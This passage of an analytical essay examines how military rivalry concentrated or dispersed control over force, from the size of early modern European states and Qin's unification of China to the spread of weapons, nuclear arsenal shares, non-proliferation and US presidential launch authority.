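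Abramson's explanation is that money could buy soldiers. Before the French Revolution introduced mass conscription, a rich city could hire an army for the season, along with the latest artillery. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while the French army had about 14,000 at the end of the Hundred Years War. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60% higher than France's. Small states therefore multiplied in the belt of trading towns from the Low Countries to northern Italy, and large ones formed where towns were scarce.

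Small states might have caused towns to grow, rather than the reverse. To account for this, Abramson used long-term changes in temperature that made land better or worse for growing wheat. These changes affected how many townspeople an area could feed, and he argues that they affected borders only in this way. He estimates that doubling the urban population of a square of 10,000 square kilometres added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state.

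Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, used Abramson's own maps to defend Tilly. In these data the number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790. Because a count ignores size, they also calculated the HHI of territory. It rose from 900 to 2,300 on the 10,000-point scale, equivalent to going from eleven equal-sized states to just over four. Abramson and Cederman's team therefore describe the same Europe, in which most states were tiny while most of the land was passing to a few large ones. Land share is probably a better guide than the number of states to how concentrated control over armies was, although Venice shows that it was an imperfect one.

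To find out whether war caused the change, Cederman and colleagues matched the maps with records of 346 wars between states. They attributed a gain to war only if the state that gained the land and the state that lost it had just fought on opposite sides. Prussia grew mostly through war, as did Russia from the mid-sixteenth century. The Habsburgs grew first through marriage and later by conquering Ottoman land, and France gained slightly more land peacefully than by force. Across all pairs of states, larger states took more from smaller ones, and did so much faster in wartime. States that had gained land through earlier wars went on to gain more, which is increasing dominance measured in territory.

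The wars also help explain why Abramson found large states more fragile. Small states were much more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but the reverse was true in peacetime. Many of the states that vanished without a war did so through dynastic unions.

The evidence for Tilly's argument is strong but incomplete. When the analysis compared each state only with itself over time, the tendency of past conquests to produce new ones became too small to distinguish from zero. The tendency largely held when the analysis compared each pair of states only with itself, which is the more precise test. Because wars can't be assigned at random, an underlying advantage such as a good tax system could have produced both wars and growth. The method may also undercount coercion, because it treats a province surrendered under threat as a peaceful gain.

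Some scholars put more weight on agreement among rulers. *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee, 2018) models fixed borders as a cartel. Rulers who recognise one another's territory don't have to compete for subjects, so they can keep taxes high. This arrangement resembles the machine-tool agreement of 1986.

Cederman and colleagues also followed the territorial HHI to 2003 with a second set of maps. It stayed above 3,000 through the nineteenth century, dropped to about 2,200 after the First World War, and briefly reached 3,700 during the Second. It was about 2,600 during the Cold War and fell to 1,700 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, the lowest level since the early seventeenth century. Europe's territory therefore became less concentrated over the century that included its most destructive wars. Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism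 broke up empires and that new norms discouraged conquest. Their figures exclude colonies, so a world index would presumably have risen more steeply while European states were seizing land overseas, and fallen further when they lost it.

### Why China unified and Europe did not

Competition among the states of ancient China ended with one state in control. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares the Chinese states of 656–221 BC with the European states of 1495–1815. Both groups fought constantly, formed alliances and built territorial governments. For three centuries China seemed to fit Waltz's balance-of-power theory, as coalitions or rivals stopped one ambitious state after another. Then Qin, a fairly weak state on the western edge, conquered all the rest.

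Qin began its reforms in 356 BC, borrowing heavily from earlier programmes in other states, especially its neighbour Wei. It gave land to registered men and taxed most of what they produced above subsistence. It conscripted these men, rewarded them for victories, and replaced aristocrats with officials whose authority reached individual households. Before the reforms Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those.

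The other states rarely united against Qin. Its 51 wars drew only eight allied responses, and 27 of the 95 wars were fights among its six main rivals. Qin encouraged these divisions. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon an alliance with Qi, but handed over only six after he did. When a coalition under a general from Wei defeated Qin in 247 BC, Qin bribed officials to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the coalition collapsed.

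The weaker states could not save themselves by imitation either. All six had tried reforms of their own, but by 284 BC, when Qin was clearly the main threat, most had suffered crushing defeats and no longer had the resources to catch up. The budget ceiling in Richardson's arms race model has the same effect. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and even an alliance of all the other states would have been weaker than Qin.

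European rulers were no less ambitious, but for most of the period they paid for war in ways that weakened them. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates, and sold public offices to people who then pocketed part of the taxes. They could beat weaker neighbours but could seldom hold or profit from what they took. Revolutionary France introduced conscription, direct rule and promotion on merit, and under Napoleon it came close to Qin's result. But by then the sudden change had alarmed every other power, and the conquered states had too little administration for France to take over.

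Hui's comparison suggests that the outcome depended on whether a conqueror could turn new territory into more soldiers and revenue before its rivals united against it. Rivalry was intense in both places, so it can't explain the difference. With only two cases, though, nobody can tell how much was due to administration and how much to Qin's ruthlessness, which included killing defeated soldiers in large numbers so that their states could not recover.

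### How new weapons spread

A technology can end up with few holders through conquest, or because rivals survive but fail to acquire it. Waltz expected successful methods to spread because ignoring them is too dangerous for any state. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of an innovation also depends on what it takes to adopt it.

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory uses two measures. Financial intensity is how much an innovation costs, which tends to be less when civilian industry already makes similar things. Organisational capital is how readily an armed force can change the way it recruits, trains and fights. He expects more of it in forces that experiment, define their purpose broadly, and are too young to have built up many people who can block reform.

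| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads quickly and widely | Spreads to young or flexible organisations |
| **High cost** | Spreads among rich states | Spreads slowly, to very few |

Dreadnought battleships were very expensive, but they spread from Britain to other navies. Britain completed the first, HMS *Dreadnought*, in 1906. Its turbines and uniform battery of heavy guns made older battleships obsolete, and for a short time Britain had the only one. Germany began building its own the next year, and by the end of 1914 about ten navies had ships of this type, including Brazil's, which bought them from British yards. A navy that already ran battleships could use the new ones without changing who commanded or how officers won promotion. Buyers depended on the seller until delivery, however, and in August 1914 Britain seized two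 battleships that it had built for the Ottoman Empire.

Aircraft carriers spread much less. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War only Britain, Japan and the United States could fight with fleets of them. Germany launched a carrier in 1938 but never finished it. A carrier fleet needs escorts, supply ships and years of practice at landing aircraft on a moving deck. It also requires admirals who rose through gunnery to give up some of their authority to pilots. The US Congress forced part of that change in 1926 by requiring aviators to command the navy's carriers. In Britain, the air force controlled naval aircraft for most of the years between the wars. Even the Soviet Union, which could afford thousands of nuclear missiles, had no carrier for conventional jets until about 1990.

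These two cases fit the theory, but cost and organisational change are easier to judge after an innovation has spread. There could also be few carriers because many states don't need them, since a land power with no distant interests has little use for one.

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons in general have become harder to imitate. They start with Germany's battleships, which matched the *Dreadnought* within a few years because German shipyards and steelworks could already do most of the work. Modern weapons contain far more parts that have to work together. A fighter of the late 1950s might carry about a thousand lines of software, while the American F-35 carries millions. Much of the knowledge needed to make such a system work is in the habits engineering teams have developed over decades of finding and fixing faults, so a spy can't get it by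 stealing the drawings.

Gilli and Gilli's main example is China's J-20 stealth fighter. China had a great deal of stolen and public information about the American F-22, yet the J-20 entered service about twelve years after the F-22 and at first relied on Russian engines. They conclude that a rising power can no longer catch up cheaply by copying the leader.

China's progress since then weakens the article's title more than its argument. Later J-20s use Chinese engines, and in December 2024 two advanced new Chinese stealth aircraft appeared in flight. In November 2025 China commissioned the *Fujian*, a carrier that launches aircraft with electromagnetic catapults, which only the United States had previously put into service. A determined follower can evidently overcome the barrier, but China did so with the world's largest manufacturing industry and decades of heavy spending, which hardly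 any other country could match. Rivalry seems to have raised the number of countries leading in such weapons from one to two, while leaving nearly all others further behind.

### Missing states and disputed borders

All these records over-represent the states that survived. A state that fell early may have left no archive, and conquerors sometimes destroyed the archives they found. The Han historian Sima Qian reports that Qin's First Emperor ordered the burning of the other states' chronicles. Historians of Europe introduced a similar bias when they chose to cover only the great powers in many early studies. A sample of winners will nearly always show that states grew through war.

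Maps also leave out small states. Abramson found that the digital atlases lacked many minor principalities, church lands and city-states, and added them by hand. For example, two brothers divided the German county of Nassau in 1255, and one of the halves split into three in 1303, which makes four states by Abramson's rules. One of the four conquered another in 1328. The atlases treated Nassau as one continuous state, so they missed both the new states and the conquest.

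Abramson's rules for counting states are open to dispute. He counts a territory as a state if no foreign power occupies it, it can collect taxes, and it has its own executive. These rules turn much of the Holy Roman Empire into separate states. A historian who counted the empire as one state would lose many of the small survivors on which Abramson's case depends. Boix (2014) notes in *State building in historical perspective* that most researchers follow Max Weber in defining a state by its stable monopoly of coercion, but some who study modern Europe use a narrower definition. Under a strict enough definition, Europe would have had few states in 1490, so few could have disappeared later.

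Kaufman and colleagues had the same difficulty with Rome's client kingdoms and the colonies of Greek cities, and decided to count those that acted on their own, especially if they controlled armed forces. This criterion is close to the meaning of a holder, but a map can't show which states meet it. For example, maps of 1956 showed Hungary as a separate state, but the Soviet army removed its government after it announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact.

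## Nuclear weapons: how many states hold them and why so few

Nuclear weapons are easier to count than medieval states. Only ten states have ever built them, and analysts have estimated the size of most arsenals for each year since 1945. The weapons were also central to the dangerous rivalry of the Cold War, so if competition generally tends to concentrate control, the effect should appear here. This section counts each state as one holder, regardless of who within it can order a launch.

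### Holders and shares since 1945

The table's figures up to 2009 are estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reprinted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. The 2026 figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated.

| Year | Holders | Warheads | Share of the largest holder | Share of the two largest | HHI |
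|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 1949 | 2 | 236 | 99.6% | 100% | 9,916 |
| 1955 | 3 | 3,267 | 93.6% | 99.7% | 8,793 |
| 1965 | 5 | 38,458 | 83.2% | 99.1% | 7,170 |
| 1975 | 6 | 47,604 | 58.5% | 98.5% | 5,020 |
| 1986 | 7 | 70,481 | 63.8% | 98.5% | 5,276 |
| 2009 | 9 | 23,410 | 55.5% | 95.7% | 4,700 |
| 2026 | 9 | 12,187 | 44.5% | 85.8% | 3,733 |

The number of holders includes Israel from 1975 and South Africa in 1986, but the warhead totals for those years leave out their few dozen weapons. Including them would change the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Another dataset, *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, lists 2,422 American warheads in 1955, compared with 3,057 in CNDP, but the two-state share that year is still 99.6%.

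The arms race made control over nuclear weapons less concentrated. Between 1945 and 1986, the number of warheads rose from six to about 70,000, while the HHI fell by nearly half as the American monopoly became a duopoly with the Soviet Union. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), the United States was 6 to 10 years ahead of the Soviet Union in numbers during the build-up. By CNDP's figures, the Soviet arsenal overtook the American one in 1978.

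Richardson's model, in which each state arms because the other does, fits the first half of the US-Soviet arms race better than the second. Both arsenals grew until 1966, when the American one peaked at about 32,000 warheads. Over the next twenty years, the American arsenal shrank by almost a quarter while the Soviet one grew more than sixfold. If Washington had been reacting only to the Soviet total, it would have kept adding warheads. Instead, it retired thousands of battlefield and air-defence weapons and put its money into accurate long-range missiles, a shift that a warhead count doesn't show.

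The combined US and Russian share of the world's nuclear warheads began to fall noticeably only after the arms race ended. It fell almost entirely because the two countries dismantled their own weapons. All the other nuclear states together had about 1,100 warheads in 1986 and 1,725 in 2026, so if the United States and Russia had kept their 1986 arsenals, they would still hold 97.6% of the world's warheads. Kristensen and colleagues note that most of this dismantling took place in the 1990s, when rivalry between the two was weak.

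The number of usable warheads has since begun to rise again, though slowly. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that armed forces had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, not counting those in storage awaiting dismantlement. The United States and Russia held about 83% of the usable warheads, a share that Kristensen and Korda expect to keep falling as other arsenals grow. China's stockpile grew from about 600 to 620 during 2025. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row.

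Warhead shares probably overstate how concentrated nuclear power is. Extra weapons add little once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Russia has about ninety times as many warheads as North Korea, but North Korea's sixty or so may be enough to deter an invasion. Kristensen and colleagues report that only the two largest holders currently see a need for more than a few hundred. In Schmalensee's model of advertising, a market with such weak rewards for outspending a rival would have room for many competitors. The rewards for outspending rivals therefore can't explain why only nine states hold nuclear weapons.

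### How the American monopoly ended

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. The Soviet test came close to Bush and Conant's estimate, but it surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

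Stalin had approved a small bomb programme during the war and made it a top priority within weeks of Hiroshima. Lavrenti Beria, the chief of the secret police, took charge and used prisoners to dig mines and build plants. The main bottleneck was uranium, which Soviet teams found in occupied Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. As Bush and Conant had also warned, the United States could not monopolise the raw material.

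Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, though it still needed uranium and reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that even security as strict as that of Los Alamos would not have kept rival teams far behind. A second state would probably have acquired the bomb in the early 1950s without any spying, since Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, tested its own in 1952 after the US Congress had cut off cooperation.

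The United States could also have tried to stop the Soviet programme by force, and a few Americans openly favoured this. In 1950 the head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him, and President Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

Truman's restraint came partly from weakness. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American arsenal at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and CNDP's estimate is 32. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because in 1955 the United States had about fifteen warheads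 for every Soviet one and President Eisenhower still rejected a preventive war.

The Soviet Union redoubled its efforts when it had no bombs at all, whereas the follower in the preemption model gives up when a rival gets slightly ahead. Its response fits the example in which the follower has more at stake than the leader.

### The Baruch Plan

While it still had its monopoly, the United States offered to give it up. In early 1946 a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal asked a group of experts, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to design a system of international control. They decided that inspecting national bomb plants would not be enough. Instead, an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own all the uranium mines and every plant that could help to make a weapon. Countries could still run power stations, using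 fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. (The experts thought such treatment was possible, but it wasn't.)

This plan to prevent an arms race would have concentrated possession more completely than any arms race has, because a single international organisation would have owned everything. Its designers wanted to distribute the organisation's plants among several countries, so that no state would have a decisive advantage if the arrangement broke down.

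Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, changed it in ways that made a Soviet refusal more likely. He left mining and refining to private companies. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and proposed that no member of the Security Council could veto it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could have quit partway through, having learned a great deal and given up very little.

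Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded a few days later by proposing the reverse order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States, the only country with bombs, would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the American proposal in December, ten members supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it.

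Soviet leaders had good reason to see the plan as unequal. The United States would have given up its bombs but kept the engineers who knew how to make them, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before it learned how. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 analysis cited by Hatz, conclude that Soviet leaders rejected the plan because they thought it would lock in American dominance.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks faced enough separate obstacles to fail even if negotiators had removed one of them. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and distrust between them had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 American officials had lost whatever hope they had of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Baruch's fight over the veto was probably pointless, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty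 would have been war.

Zaidi and Dafoe also draw the more encouraging lesson that a sufficiently alarming technology can win official support for proposals that would normally seem naive. This support can be cynical and short-lived, and they caution that the episode is a single case with much thinner records on the Soviet side. The Soviet bomb programme continued throughout the talks, so a fairer offer might have changed little unless it had persuaded Stalin that he could be safe without a bomb.

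### How many states tried

France became a nuclear power after Britain, in 1960, and China followed in 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared a world of fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s. His fear was reasonable, since many states were at least considering nuclear weapons.

Political scientists divide efforts to get nuclear weapons into three stages. In the dataset that Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published in 2004, a state *explores* nuclear weapons if its leaders authorise work on the option or tie nuclear research to defence agencies. It *pursues* them once it makes a high-level decision to build them or develops technology that has no other use, and *acquires* them when it first tests or possesses a working device. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke compiled a rival dataset, and Philipp Bleek has updated and corrected the earlier lists. Roughly thirty states have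 explored nuclear weapons, about twenty have pursued them, and ten have acquired them. The datasets differ on several dates and on whether to count a few states at all, because governments hide such decisions and civilian reactors can also be used for weapons programmes.

Few states hold nuclear weapons mainly because most countries abandoned their programmes or never started one, since conquest has not eliminated any holder. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* finds that more than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing nuclear weapons in the late 1970s and that almost all of them stopped. Recently, only Syria has considered them and only Iran has pursued them. South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled its whole arsenal.

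### Cost, guarantees and the treaty

Cost and technical difficulty do not fully explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. They were serious barriers in the 1940s, when the Manhattan Project cost about two billion dollars at the time and most countries could not have copied it. But by Horowitz's measures, the bomb requires a lot of money and fairly little change to the armed forces, so rich states should have adopted it widely. Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden could all have built one decades ago, and Pakistan and North Korea built theirs while they were poor.

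Money may matter less than management. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that successful programmes that started before 1970 took about seven years, while later ones took about seventeen. He blames the slowdown on leaders who bullied their scientists and put loyalty before competence. This may explain why Libya and Iraq failed, but it does little to explain why capable democracies such as Sweden stopped.

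Security guarantees offer a better explanation for the rich states. A country that trusts a nuclear-armed ally to defend it has less need for its own bomb. Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with such a guarantee were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, though earlier studies had been less consistent. Under NATO's nuclear sharing, the United States also keeps bombs at allied air bases. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there are 100 to 120 of them, in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. Allied pilots could drop some of these bombs in wartime, but only if the American president released them.

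Security guarantees don't always stop allies from building nuclear weapons. Britain and France were both in NATO when they built their bombs, and President de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. It stopped after the United States used its guarantee as leverage, threatening to withdraw it, and pressed France to cancel the sale of a plant that could extract plutonium.

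The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and in force since 1970, is the most visible restraint. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections of their civilian nuclear facilities. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Under the treaty, only countries that tested a device before 1967 count as nuclear powers, which limits the category to the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

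It is hard to tell how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, because states that didn't want a bomb had the least reason not to sign. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this self-selection and still found that members were considerably less likely to seek nuclear weapons. A statistical correction can't fully capture what leaders privately wanted, but the treaty's inspections at least made cheating riskier and reassured neighbours who might otherwise have armed.

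### Inhibition and collusion

Both the guarantees and the treaty depended on the great powers, and two theories explain why those powers supported them. The historian Francis Gavin argues that since 1945 the United States has pursued "strategies of inhibition". It has tried to keep nuclear weapons from friends as well as enemies, because even a small arsenal limits what a much stronger country can do. Its methods have included alliances, arms sales, export controls, sanctions, sabotage and threats of attack. He argues that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was a goal in its own right, alongside containing the Soviet Union, and that it outlasted the Cold War.

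Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) see the non-proliferation system as collusion between the superpowers, much like a cartel that keeps out new firms. An invented example shows why both superpowers might want this. Suppose an ally's bomb benefits its own superpower by 2, because that superpower can then spend less on protecting the ally, and harms the other superpower by 5. If both let an ally arm, each ends up 3 worse off than if both had held their allies back. If only one lets its ally arm, it gains 2 and the other loses 5. Both therefore do better with mutual restraint, but each has a reason to cheat, so they need rules and some way to check compliance.

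The history fits this logic fairly well. In the 1950s each superpower helped an ally. The Soviet Union gave China plans, equipment and training until 1959, and the United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against China's programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested its bomb the next year. The United States was also considering a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and mixed crews, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. After the United States dropped the idea, the two governments could agree on the main terms of the NPT.

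The United States and the Soviet Union continued to work together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even while arming against each other. After India's test in 1974, both joined a group of suppliers that restricted exports of nuclear technology. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviets told the Americans, and pressure from both, along with France and others, made South Africa abandon the test. South Africa still built six bombs, which shows how little even the two superpowers could do to stop a government that was already isolated.

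According to Hatz's summary of Boudreaux and colleagues, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1965 the United States still had 83% of the world's warheads and the Soviet Union 16%, but 6,000 Soviet warheads were enough to make Americans vulnerable.

Gavin's theory better explains what happened after 1991, when the United States kept trying to prevent new arsenals even though it no longer had a Soviet partner to collude with. It pressed Libya to give up its nuclear programme, invaded Iraq partly on the false claim that Iraq had revived its own, and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 after Israel had done the same. The two theories are compatible for the Cold War years, since a country that wants to keep others from getting the bomb will usually welcome help from its main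 rival.

### Did rivalry keep the number small?

Rivalry led several states to build nuclear weapons. The United States began its programme because it feared a German bomb. The Soviet Union rushed to match the United States, and China wanted a bomb after American nuclear threats in the 1950s. India became more interested in a bomb after it lost a border war to China in 1962 and China held its first nuclear test in 1964. Pakistan started its programme after India defeated it in 1971 and treated it as more urgent after India's 1974 test. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) described India and Pakistan as being in an arms race, India with 90 to 110 warheads and Pakistan with 100 to 120. By 2026, India had about 190 and Pakistan about 170.

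Pakistan also shows how superpower rivalry weakened the effort to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet army, so it kept sending Pakistan large amounts of aid even though US intelligence agencies knew a good deal about its bomb programme. In 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, the United States cut off most of that aid because of the programme. By then Pakistan could already build a bomb. This comes close to the comparison needed to support a causal claim, because the countries were the same but the superpower rivalry had changed.

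The break-up of the Soviet Union is a comparison from a calm period. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their territory, though Moscow kept the means to launch the long-range missiles. Ukraine had more warheads than Britain, France and China combined. The United States and Russia jointly pressed for the weapons' removal, and all three states agreed to return them to Russia. Ukraine was the last to agree, in 1994, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If the United States had been hostile to Russia, it might have preferred to have a nuclear-armed Ukraine on Russia's border.

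A neighbour's bomb has usually not been enough to make a state build its own. Japan, Taiwan and Australia did not build one after China's first test, although Taiwan tried. No Arab state has acquired one in response to Israel's, and neither Japan nor South Korea has done so since North Korea's first test in 2006. Prestige and domestic politics also influenced some of the states that did build nuclear weapons, notably France.

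There is also a serious case that rivalry kept the number down. The United States protected West Germany and Japan mainly because of the Soviet threat. Without the Cold War, it might have brought its troops home, and both countries might have wanted nuclear weapons of their own. If so, competition between the superpowers limited the number of nuclear states by giving them a reason to protect weaker ones. This argument seems right about some allies, but it doesn't explain why the superpowers also restrained unaligned countries, or why the guarantees lasted for decades after the Soviet Union collapsed.

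The timing of new arsenals modestly supports the view that cooperation between rivals reduced the number of nuclear-armed states. Six states acquired nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the NPT took effect. Only four have done so in the 56 years since, and one of them has disarmed. But the same pattern would appear if the most capable and most threatened states had built them first. Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations cleanly with statistics.

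That cooperation is now weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and Korda report that Polish officials want to host American bombs, that Germany's Friedrich Merz has asked for talks with France and Britain about sharing their nuclear weapons, and that Russia appears to be preparing a storage site in Belarus. They also discuss whether Pakistan might extend its nuclear protection to Saudi Arabia. So far, all these governments are seeking protection from, or access to, another country's arsenal. If superpower collusion was an important reason so few states have nuclear weapons, some of these governments should eventually start building their own.

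## Who controls nuclear weapons inside each state

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but in each of them very few people can order their use. In the United States only the president can. Truman claimed this authority before the Soviet Union had a bomb, so it did not begin as a response to Soviet nuclear weapons. Fear of a Soviet surprise attack later led his successors to share it.

### The Atomic Energy Act

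The US Army built the first atomic bombs, and in 1945 it backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run a new atomic agency. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bombs objected and set up a lobbying office in Washington. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation joined their campaign for civilian control. Instead of the Army-backed bill, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

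The AEC took ownership of all fissile material in the country (plutonium and enriched uranium) and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. A university could borrow small amounts for research. Congress cancelled all patents that were useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and compensated the holders.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making atomic weapons or fissile material unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was safe. Documents are normally secret only if an official decides they are, but under the Act a physicist's new calculation could be secret as soon as she wrote it down. Anyone who passed on such data to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

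The AEC also took custody of the finished bombs. The president had to approve bomb production at least once a year and could direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The Act did not specify who could order the use of the weapons.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave one agency ownership of all fissile material, but foreign rivalry was only part of the reason. The secrecy rules were meant to keep information from other countries, while Congress mainly fought over whether control should be military or civilian. Congress relaxed the monopoly during the Cold War, letting private companies own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964.

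### How the military got the bombs

In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the atomic bombs to the armed forces. Military leaders argued that troops needed to handle the weapons they would use, and that dividing control between two authorities would cause confusion in a war. Truman refused. Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman* quotes him as telling them, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon."

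Civilian custody was already weaker than the term suggested. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes a storage site with eleven Atomic Energy Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs.

The military began to gain custody of nuclear weapons because of the Korean War. Bombs of that period had a removable nuclear core. In the summer of 1950, Truman let the armed forces keep bombs without cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, while the Atomic Energy Commission kept the cores in the United States. On 6 April 1951, he transferred a small number of cores as well. Five days later, he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most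 Awful Responsibility*, reports Wellerstein's conclusion that Truman gave the military some custody to show his support for it while he removed MacArthur. The war created the demand for the weapons, but this domestic dispute seems to have influenced the timing of the transfer.

President Eisenhower went much further. In 1953 he authorised the military to hold enough cores to match the bombs it already had, and by 1959 the armed forces had custody of every weapon at a forward base, including the most powerful. A paper that White House aide Samuel Belk forwarded in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961) put the AEC's remaining share of the stockpile at under 10%. Here rivalry clearly spread control, at least physical control. By early 1960 even some allied aircraft in Europe were on fifteen-minute alert for missions with American bombs, though a US custodian had to keep the bombs under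 his control.

Coded locks reversed part of this change. A *permissive action link* keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code, so a soldier who guards it or a thief who steals it can't set it off unless the code holder provides the code. Members of Congress pressed for the locks, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO. The US submarine force was the last to get comparable controls, in about 1997 (Lewis and Tertrais 2019, *The Finger on the Button*).

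### Why the president decides alone

In Wellerstein's account, Truman went along with existing plans to use the first atomic bombs, probably thought Hiroshima was a military base, and didn't expect a second bomb within days. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he barred further atomic attacks without his approval. A National Security Council paper of September 1948, NSC-30, put the rule in writing and left the decision to the president.

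Truman wanted this rule to keep nuclear weapons away from generals who might treat them as ordinary explosives. Short warning times cannot explain it, because in 1948 the United States had no nuclear-armed enemy and an attack by bombers would have taken hours.

The speed of missiles later became another justification for letting the president alone order a nuclear strike. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take less than fifteen minutes. The president might have only a few minutes to decide whether to fire land-based missiles before an attack destroyed them, and nobody could count on a committee to meet in that time.

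The US procedure for launching nuclear weapons is built for speed. A military aide carries a list of strike options, and the president confirms his identity to an officer at the Pentagon with a code from a card. The Pentagon then sends a message of about 150 characters that contains the plan, the timing and the codes to unlock the weapons. Launching land-based missiles normally requires four officers in two separate capsules, whose job is to check that the order is genuine and turn their keys together. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) explains that once the president has given the order, nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully block it. Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but few would have the time or information to judge whether an order is legal.

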